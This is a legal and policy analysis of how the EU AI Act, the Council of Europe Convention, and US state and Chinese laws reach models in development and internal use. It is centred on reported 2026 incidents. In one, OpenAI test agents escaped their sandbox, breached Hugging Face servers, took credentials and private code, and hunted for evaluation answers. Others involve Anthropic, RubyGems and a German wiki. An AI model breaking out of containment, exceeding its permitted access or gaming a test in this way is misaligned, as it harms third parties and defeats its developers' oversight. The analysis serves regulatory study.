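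The successor becomes a product for others only when the company sells it, and by then the company may have stopped using the agent. If the duties for the agent's model began only at that point, they would come too late to affect how the agent worked. A regulator would therefore want to include products that the company plans to sell, but Recital 97 does not mention planned sales.

### Guidance from the Commission and commentary after the summer of 2026

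The Commission has not said how its approach applies to a model that builds other models. It had promised to clarify duties during the development phase in the questions and answers that accompanied the Code of Practice. But *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, finds no significant explanation of those duties in the final text. Orrick also notes that every example of placing a model on the market now refers expressly to the EU market, which makes it harder to apply the example of internal processes to models used outside the EU.

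The subject became more urgent after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI stated in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Drawing on this statement, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply to models that companies deploy only internally, and that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She considers the question of scope especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens through internal use.

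The label "internal-only research model" does not settle whether the law covers a model, because a company can use the same model for both experiments and ordinary programming. An experiment might fall under one of the research exclusions, but the programming would not, and under Recital 97 it could bring the model into scope.

Officials have since spoken about testing, but not directly about everyday use by staff. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an unnamed European Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Taken literally, this statement does not cover an agent that has finished testing and is in daily use at the company. The Commission also convened its scientific panel of independent experts on 9 October 2026 to discuss recursive self-improvement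 and incidents in which developers lost control of models.

### How the AI Office would learn about internal use

When a company releases a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only internally gets no such outside scrutiny, so officials depend on what the company tells them. To decide whether the Act applies, the AI Office would need to know how capable the model is and what staff do with it. The company could refuse to provide that information by arguing that the Act does not apply.

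The Code of Practice only partly solves this problem. Companies that signed its safety chapter must report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, even if they never release the model. But Kwon and Casper note that the detailed Model Reports, which contain test results and descriptions of capabilities, are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. If the integration rule in Recital 97 applied, which is disputed, starting internal use would count as placing the model on the market, and the company would have to submit a Model Report too.

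Internal systems also change more often than products. A company might assess an agent in January and then train it further on its private code every day in February. Under the Code, the company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case. The company makes that judgment itself, and could treat each day's change as too small to matter.

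Outsiders cannot easily check even which model versions are on sale. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions were available in the EU.

### Four cases

The table classifies four cases under the competing readings. In each case, the company has not released any model from the same pre-training run and does not qualify for the scientific research exclusion.

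| Case | AI system | Model, if Recital 97 can extend the article | Model, if placing on the market requires supply to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model midway through pre-training | Outside the Act | No duties based on internal use | No duties based on internal use |
| Unreleased coding agent that staff in Paris use to build its successor | Within the Act, with few duties | Duties apply if the work is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights | No duties until release |
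| Same agent used only in California, with results sent to Paris | Probably within the Act through its output, with few duties | Probably no duties, because the agent is not in use in the EU | No duties until release |
| Laboratory that never releases a product | Within the Act if staff in the EU use the system or its output | Probably no duties, unless the use affects people's rights | No duties |

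**A model midway through pre-training** is not yet used in the company's work, though engineers may load a snapshot to check its progress. Article 2(8) exempts this activity, subject to the separate dispute about duties before a planned release. That changes if the company gives staff a late snapshot to use in their work, as Anthropic did. The Commission regards the snapshot and the version still in training as the same model, so if the snapshot counted as placed on the market, the version still in training would too.

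**The coding agent in Paris** is the most evenly balanced case. The company supplies the system for its own use in the EU, which is what Article 3(11) describes. Whether the duties for the model apply then depends on two disputed points: whether Recital 97 can extend the article, and whether building a successor is essential to a product for others. Neither point matters if the agent's model comes from the same pre-training run as one the company already sells in the EU, because the Commission would then regard the model as already on the market, and the duties would apply however staff used the new version.

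If staff use the agent only in California, the company does not put it into service under Article 3(11), which requires own use in the Union, so the integration rule in Recital 97 does not apply. Article 2(1)(c) may still cover the system once staff in Paris use its results, but it does not extend to the model. The position would be different if engineers in Paris gave the agent instructions over the internet, because "own use in the Union" more naturally refers to the people using the system, who would be in the EU, than to the computers in California. A company could therefore avoid the stronger claim that it has put the agent into service by blocking its European offices from the agent and sending them only finished work. This would be easy to do and would not change the risk of an accident in California.

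**A laboratory that never releases a product** is even further from the market. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said then that it would build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else. Companies can change such plans, but if a laboratory kept to one, its internal processes could not be essential to a product or service, because it would have none. Unless its model affected people's rights, the model would fit the exemption in Recital 97 almost perfectly, even if it were the most capable in the world. The laboratory might also have a better claim than its competitors to the scientific research exclusion, because it would have no commercial product to improve. But if it sold medicines that the model had designed, the model could become essential to a product for others, even if nobody outside the laboratory had ever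 used the model.

### Questions for further guidance and the courts

Under the text of the Act, a company can put an AI system into service without giving it to anyone else. Doing so in the EU ends that system's protection under Article 2(8), wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting a general-purpose model into service, so applying the Act's duties for such models to internal use requires a further argument.

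The Commission could also revise its guidelines to explain when testing by staff becomes use, whether remote access from Paris counts as use in the Union, and whether a process can be essential to a product that does not exist yet. Companies would then know what the AI Office expects of them.

Guidelines cannot settle whether Recital 97 can make a model that never leaves the company count as "placed on the market". That would take an amendment to the Act or a ruling by the Court of Justice. One likely route to the EU courts is a challenge to a Commission decision, such as a fine for withholding information about a model that the company considers outside the Act.

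## The 2026 breaches by models under test and the dispute over the AI Act's reach

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers. The AI Office then had to work out whether it could investigate tests carried out before release. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act required the companies to report the breaches.

### The breach of Hugging Face

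Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. It had switched off safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. The models got out and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

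Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype afterward. In its first statement, OpenAI called only the prototype "pre-release", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product. The prototype did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

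In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other online services. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

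The report also lists warnings from before the breach:

- In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July a further alert led OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

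OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

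### Anthropic, RubyGems and the German wiki

The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* and the essay *The Courtesy Regime* both say that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Press reports describe the model as recent and under test, but Anthropic may already have been selling it, since companies also test models they have released.

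On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The agents were running in tests, but it isn't clear which model they used.

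In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September.

| Incident | When it happened | Effect on others | Status of the model | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | 41 servers, credentials, private code and some data | Unreleased prototype, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | Yes |
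| Anthropic's three intrusions | Published 30 July 2026 | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Under test; release status unclear | Unclear |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Disputed: harmless use or attempted attack | Under test; release status unclear | No, as of 18 September |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | About 18,000 unwanted posts | Unclear | Accounts conflict |

On 18 September Google reported another case, in which a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The department processed none of them. The model had used a real page after the practice page failed to load,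 and no hacking was involved.

### The Commission's response

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The topics included security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

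In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. It told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that it would assess incidents case by case and was working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Euractiv reported on 18 September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

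It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, also from September, cites the Commission as saying that it had. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed late.

On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The office had asked them for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article. The Commission's scientific panel had just warned that many incidents might be going unreported.

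On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work and on recent incidents. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Neither the briefing nor the questioning is a finding that either company broke the Act, and the Commission had announced no fine by early December.

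If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, with help from independent experts and access to source code (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would first have to restore the prototype. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot keep models off the European market and can at most impose fines. Article 93 does allow the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but Scannell's point has some force for a prototype that no customer ever had, because there is nothing to withdraw. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described a related problem in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), which is that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out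 what they can require instead, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem.

### Whether the research model was on the market

The prototype was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable, so its abilities would easily qualify it as a general-purpose model. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release, and its duties apply to companies that place their models on the market. OpenAI trained and tested the prototype without planning to sell it, so a plain reading of the text favours OpenAI.

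The Commission has suggested two ways around this. It told MLex that internal use of a model, "such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic", might count as placing it on the market. Under Recital 97, internal use can count when it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. The first condition is hard to meet here because, although OpenAI runs such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, it was never going to release this model. The second condition is easier to meet, at least if the data the agents took from Hugging Face included personal data.

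A model's legal status would then change when a test went wrong, so the company could not know beforehand which duties it had. A duty to assess risks is also of little use if it begins after the accident. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

The other suggestion came from the Commission official who told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. However, a model can affect the market without being placed on it. Placing a model on the market requires a supply, and nobody supplied the prototype to Hugging Face. Scannell doubts that an escape during development amounts to putting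 the agent into service.

That official's statement is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's insistence to Soares in September that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run. Perhaps the Commission believes that the duties apply throughout testing but chooses to enforce them only after an escape. A company could reasonably ask where the Act makes that distinction.

The Commission may have a better argument based on the prototype's origins. OpenAI describes the May and June work as reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, which starts from an existing model. If that model came from the same pre-training run as one on sale in the EU, the Commission's guidelines would treat the prototype as a version of the released model. The prototype would then already have been on the market, whatever OpenAI intended. Similar scale does not prove that the models share a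 pre-training run, but the AI Office can ask for the training records.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a simpler case. If it was on sale in the EU in July, its provider had the full set of duties under the AI Act, and switching off safeguards for a test did not make it a different model.

### Whether an escape counts as real-world testing

The pre-release exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing partly by its aim, which must be to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The agents were in one sense tested in the real world, since they attacked Hugging Face's live servers, but OpenAI was trying to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. It had no plan to collect data from Hugging Face and didn't know that its agents were there.

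An accident therefore fits the definition poorly. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, treats it as settled that Article 2(8) excludes the case, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. This does not account for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is the most natural reading for the prototype.

Uuk rejected this result when he spoke to MLex, arguing that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. A court that agreed could reason that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, and that breaking into another company's servers is none of these. The exclusion would then cover the evaluation only until the agent escaped.

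The warnings in May and June strengthen that argument. If a laboratory learns that its agents are getting onto the internet and continues the test because the results are useful, it is from then on knowingly testing them outside the simulation. OpenAI's conduct was less clear-cut. One team had seen agents reach the internet, and the staff who handled the June alert let the evaluation continue, but OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not understand what the agents' communication meant. A regulator would have to decide whose knowledge to attribute to the company.

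Even if the Commission won on this point and OpenAI could not rely on Article 2(8), OpenAI could still argue that the prototype was not a general-purpose model under the Act's definition, or that OpenAI had never become its provider. If either argument succeeded, the duties in Article 55 would not apply to the prototype. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers when a company is still testing a model.

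### When an incident must be reported

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report both to the AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

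The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The hacking of a company does not clearly fit any of these categories. Hugging Face suffered no irreversible disruption, and it is debatable whether stealing code counts as serious harm to property. If the agents took personal data, a breach of data-protection rules is the category most likely to apply. The Commission's list of examples is broader and includes cyberattacks, so it would plainly cover this case.

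OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It may have accepted that it had to, or it may have wanted to avoid a dispute over whether it did.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The part played by GPT-5.6 Sol shows how narrow the difference could be. If a released model contributes to a serious incident, its provider has to report it, even if an unreleased one did most of the work. Without GPT-5.6 Sol, the same break-in would leave the AI Office with a harder case:

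- If the prototype shared a pre-training run with a model on sale in the EU, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the developer would have to report.
- If the prototype came from a separate run and the developer planned to release it, the duty would depend on the unresolved conflict between Article 55 and Article 2(8).
- If the developer never planned to release it, there would be no duty unless the test itself counted as placing the model on the market.

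The damage to Hugging Face would be the same in all three cases. Constantin also doubts that the reporting rules apply to the prototype, but Andrš thinks the Act may cover models kept in-house, which would make more of these incidents reportable.

The RubyGems dispute is also about how much harm a company must cause before it has to report. OpenAI says its agents fetched public information, which would not be a serious incident. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but the Act's definition of a serious incident covers results, not attempts. The Commission confirmed that it had no formal report, but this does not prove that OpenAI had to file one. Based on which incidents OpenAI did and did not report, Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious" narrowly.

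The Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines, which The Next Web gives as five or fifteen days, depending on the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If the deadlines ran from that day, a report was due by 25 July or 4 August. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. If that incident was serious enough to require a report, one first sent after the confirmation would probably have missed both deadlines.

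The dates also matter for penalties, because the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It would struggle to fine a company for filing a report a few days late in July. It would have a stronger case if a report due in May were still missing in September, because the failure would have continued after its enforcement powers took effect.

### The same facts under the Convention

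The Council of Europe's Convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if it had been released. Whether it covers the prototype depends on how OpenAI ran the test, regardless of whether the prototype had a market or OpenAI intended to sell it.

The July test very probably falls outside the exemption. Before the first warnings, OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test in a sealed environment threatened nobody. A critic would reply that the test asked highly capable models to break into software with safeguards off, and that "potential" interference requires only a realistic chance of failure. The critic's case was much stronger by late May, because agents had already reached the internet from training runs. A hacking test that continued after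 that could foreseeably reach other people's data, which the right to privacy protects.

It is less certain that the smaller incidents had the potential to interfere with rights. Fetching public information from RubyGems interferes with nobody's rights, though the attempted attack the researchers describe might have. An incomplete visa form is a nuisance to officials, but it could harm a real traveller if filed in that person's name. Because the Convention covers potential interference, a government would not have to wait for harm before addressing the risk.

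This reasoning would not have applied to OpenAI in July, because the treaty was not in force. Even if it had been, the EU applies the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so OpenAI's obligations there would still have depended on the disputed wording of Article 2(8).

### The other laws that applied

Computer-crime, data-protection and liability rules still applied to the Hugging Face break-in despite the research exclusions, and those rules contain no general exception for AI experiments.

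Data-protection law is the most straightforward. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a personal data breach still counts as one when no human carried out the attack. An organisation that holds the data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty helps the people whose data leaked, but it falls primarily on the hacked organisation. The regulator would learn what happened to the data but perhaps very little about the model.

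Criminal law is harder to apply. Offences of unauthorised access generally require intent, and OpenAI says it neither ordered nor foresaw what its agents did. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the break-in, or an offence that requires only recklessness.

A civil claim can often rest on carelessness instead, so the warnings in May and June would be important evidence. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny). In the EU, Gori pointed Soares to the new Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether a developer should only have to say that it didn't want the escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one. The directive covers only products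 placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the July breaches. With an unreleased model, there would also be the same dispute over whether it had been placed on the market.

The exclusions may have removed the duties that apply before anyone is hurt. It is difficult to say whether those duties would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had already signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to managing risks during development, and its own monitoring had picked up signs of trouble. The failure was in how staff responded. A binding duty backed by fines might have made them stop the evaluation in June, but OpenAI's account does not establish that.

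The evidence on reporting is firmer. The public learned about the Hugging Face breach from the victim, about RubyGems and the wiki from independent researchers, and about Anthropic's intrusions because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies still decide how, when and what to report. A wider reporting duty would partly address this, but companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation even after a report. OpenAI could therefore meet its reporting duty without any outsider examining why its staff let the evaluation continue in June.

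## How laws outside Europe treat development and internal use

Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether OpenAI had placed on the market the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. California's law on frontier models avoids that dispute, because its main trigger is how much computation was used to train a model. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach. China's main rules on generative AI, by contrast, apply only when a company offers a service to the public.

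### Earlier American attempts to regulate training

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the US federal government on training itself, whether or not they planned to sell the model. The requirement applied to training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report runs they were conducting or planning, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

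In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

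A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sets no conditions for starting a training run. It mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and to follow the procedures they publish.

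### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

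Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model under SB 53. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered. So a company can't avoid the law by dividing one model's training into several stages. SB 53 does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts.

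A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear when the model is covered, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computation. If an agent caused harm halfway through a company's first large run, the company could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model. But the law also refers to someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can count as one before training ends.

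Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they have no specific duties concerning internal use. A laboratory with no products, as Safe Superintelligence at first planned to be, might therefore earn too little for those duties to apply, however capable its model.

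#### Risk from internal use

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the third party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. Giving employees access is therefore not deployment and does not require the public transparency report that accompanies a release. The law addresses internal use separately.

Each large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. The framework has to cover

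- how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes risks that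 arise before release. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

SB 53 imposes an indirect duty to assess internal use. It requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, but does not prescribe tests or their frequency. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little, but it can be fined for breaking the promises it does make. For example, if its framework committed it to stopping a test whenever agents reached the internet without permission, continuing the test could violate the law even if nobody was hurt.

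#### Reports to the state

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. Under this wording, a company that carried out no assessment would have nothing to summarise. It might still have violated its framework, but the office would struggle to tell whether it had skipped a required assessment.

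All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form asks whether the incident involved internal use. An incident qualifies if

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, leads to death or injury;
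- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach fits this list poorly. It would not matter that OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, but the breach is not known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting it is deception, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI's own staff. But California would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. If the breach did qualify and the prototype had used enough computation, a report would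 have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

The public might not know whether a company had filed such a report, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. However, the emergency office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to other authorities, including the federal government, but the law gives no similar permission for internal-use summaries.

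Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least 15 times as high.

The state also relies on employees to report risks. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

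### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act closer to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Of the three laws, only California's had its main duties in force in December 2026.

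All three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations and revenue limit for large developers. New York and Illinois also require frameworks and summaries covering internal use, but companies there need the state's agreement to replace the three-month schedule. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That period starts no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

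New York and Illinois both require disclosure from large developers that develop frontier models, even if they don't deploy them. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same rule, which starts on 1 January 2027. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois. In New York, they must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

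The rule requires a company to register, but not to get a licence to train a model. The company's statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It does not have to cover the model's abilities, its training plans or how staff use it. In Illinois, a company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A year of these penalties would total $365,000, which is very little compared with the cost of a large training run.

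The registration duty also depends on location. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in California would not have to register in New York or Illinois. If engineers in a New York office helped train it, the company would be developing it "in part" in New York. New York applies the same limit to its entire Act.

Of the three states, only New York expressly exempts academic research. The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a public research consortium. Without it, a university that trained a large enough model might count as a large developer, since some universities have revenues above $500 million. None of the three states has a research exemption for companies.

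Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as its main addition to the other states' laws. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check whether the company has complied with its framework and disclosure duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may require review on its premises and forbid copying. A redacted report goes to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general and the public. The audit could reveal that a company had skipped an internal-use assessment it had promised, but the auditor does not have to test the model.

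The framework duty in Illinois also starts in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act gives no separate date for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so these duties presumably start when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies would then have to provide summaries of their internal-use assessments a year before they needed the framework that governs those assessments.

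### Federal proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version introduced in July relied on independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. These could extend to unreleased models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but a company that kept a model in-house might never need approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion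 draft, would reach furthest into development by placing government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. But the FRONTIER Act developed from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which contained a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That block could have suspended much of what California, New York and Illinois require before release.

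### China's exemption for work not offered to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering such a service.

The exemption has no computation threshold and does not require a scientific purpose. A company in Hangzhou could train a frontier model and let thousands of its engineers use it to build a successor without coming under the Measures. The AI Act is less clear on this point, because the same internal use might count as placing the model on the market.

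Once the company offers a public service, some of its duties cover work done before the release. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully obtained training data and foundation models. Article 17 also requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A company that plans a release therefore has reasons to keep records during training.

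Two later measures left the exemption intact. The labelling rules in force since September 2025 apply to online service providers already covered by earlier regulations. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. The article supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but imposes no duties on particular training runs.

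China also regulates research through trial measures on ethics review, which have been in force since December 2023 and cover scientific and technological work at companies as well as universities. The measures require an additional expert review for the development of certain AI models and systems, including those that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. This review can apply before release, but it depends on the type of project, not the amount of computation used, so a general coding model might not need it.

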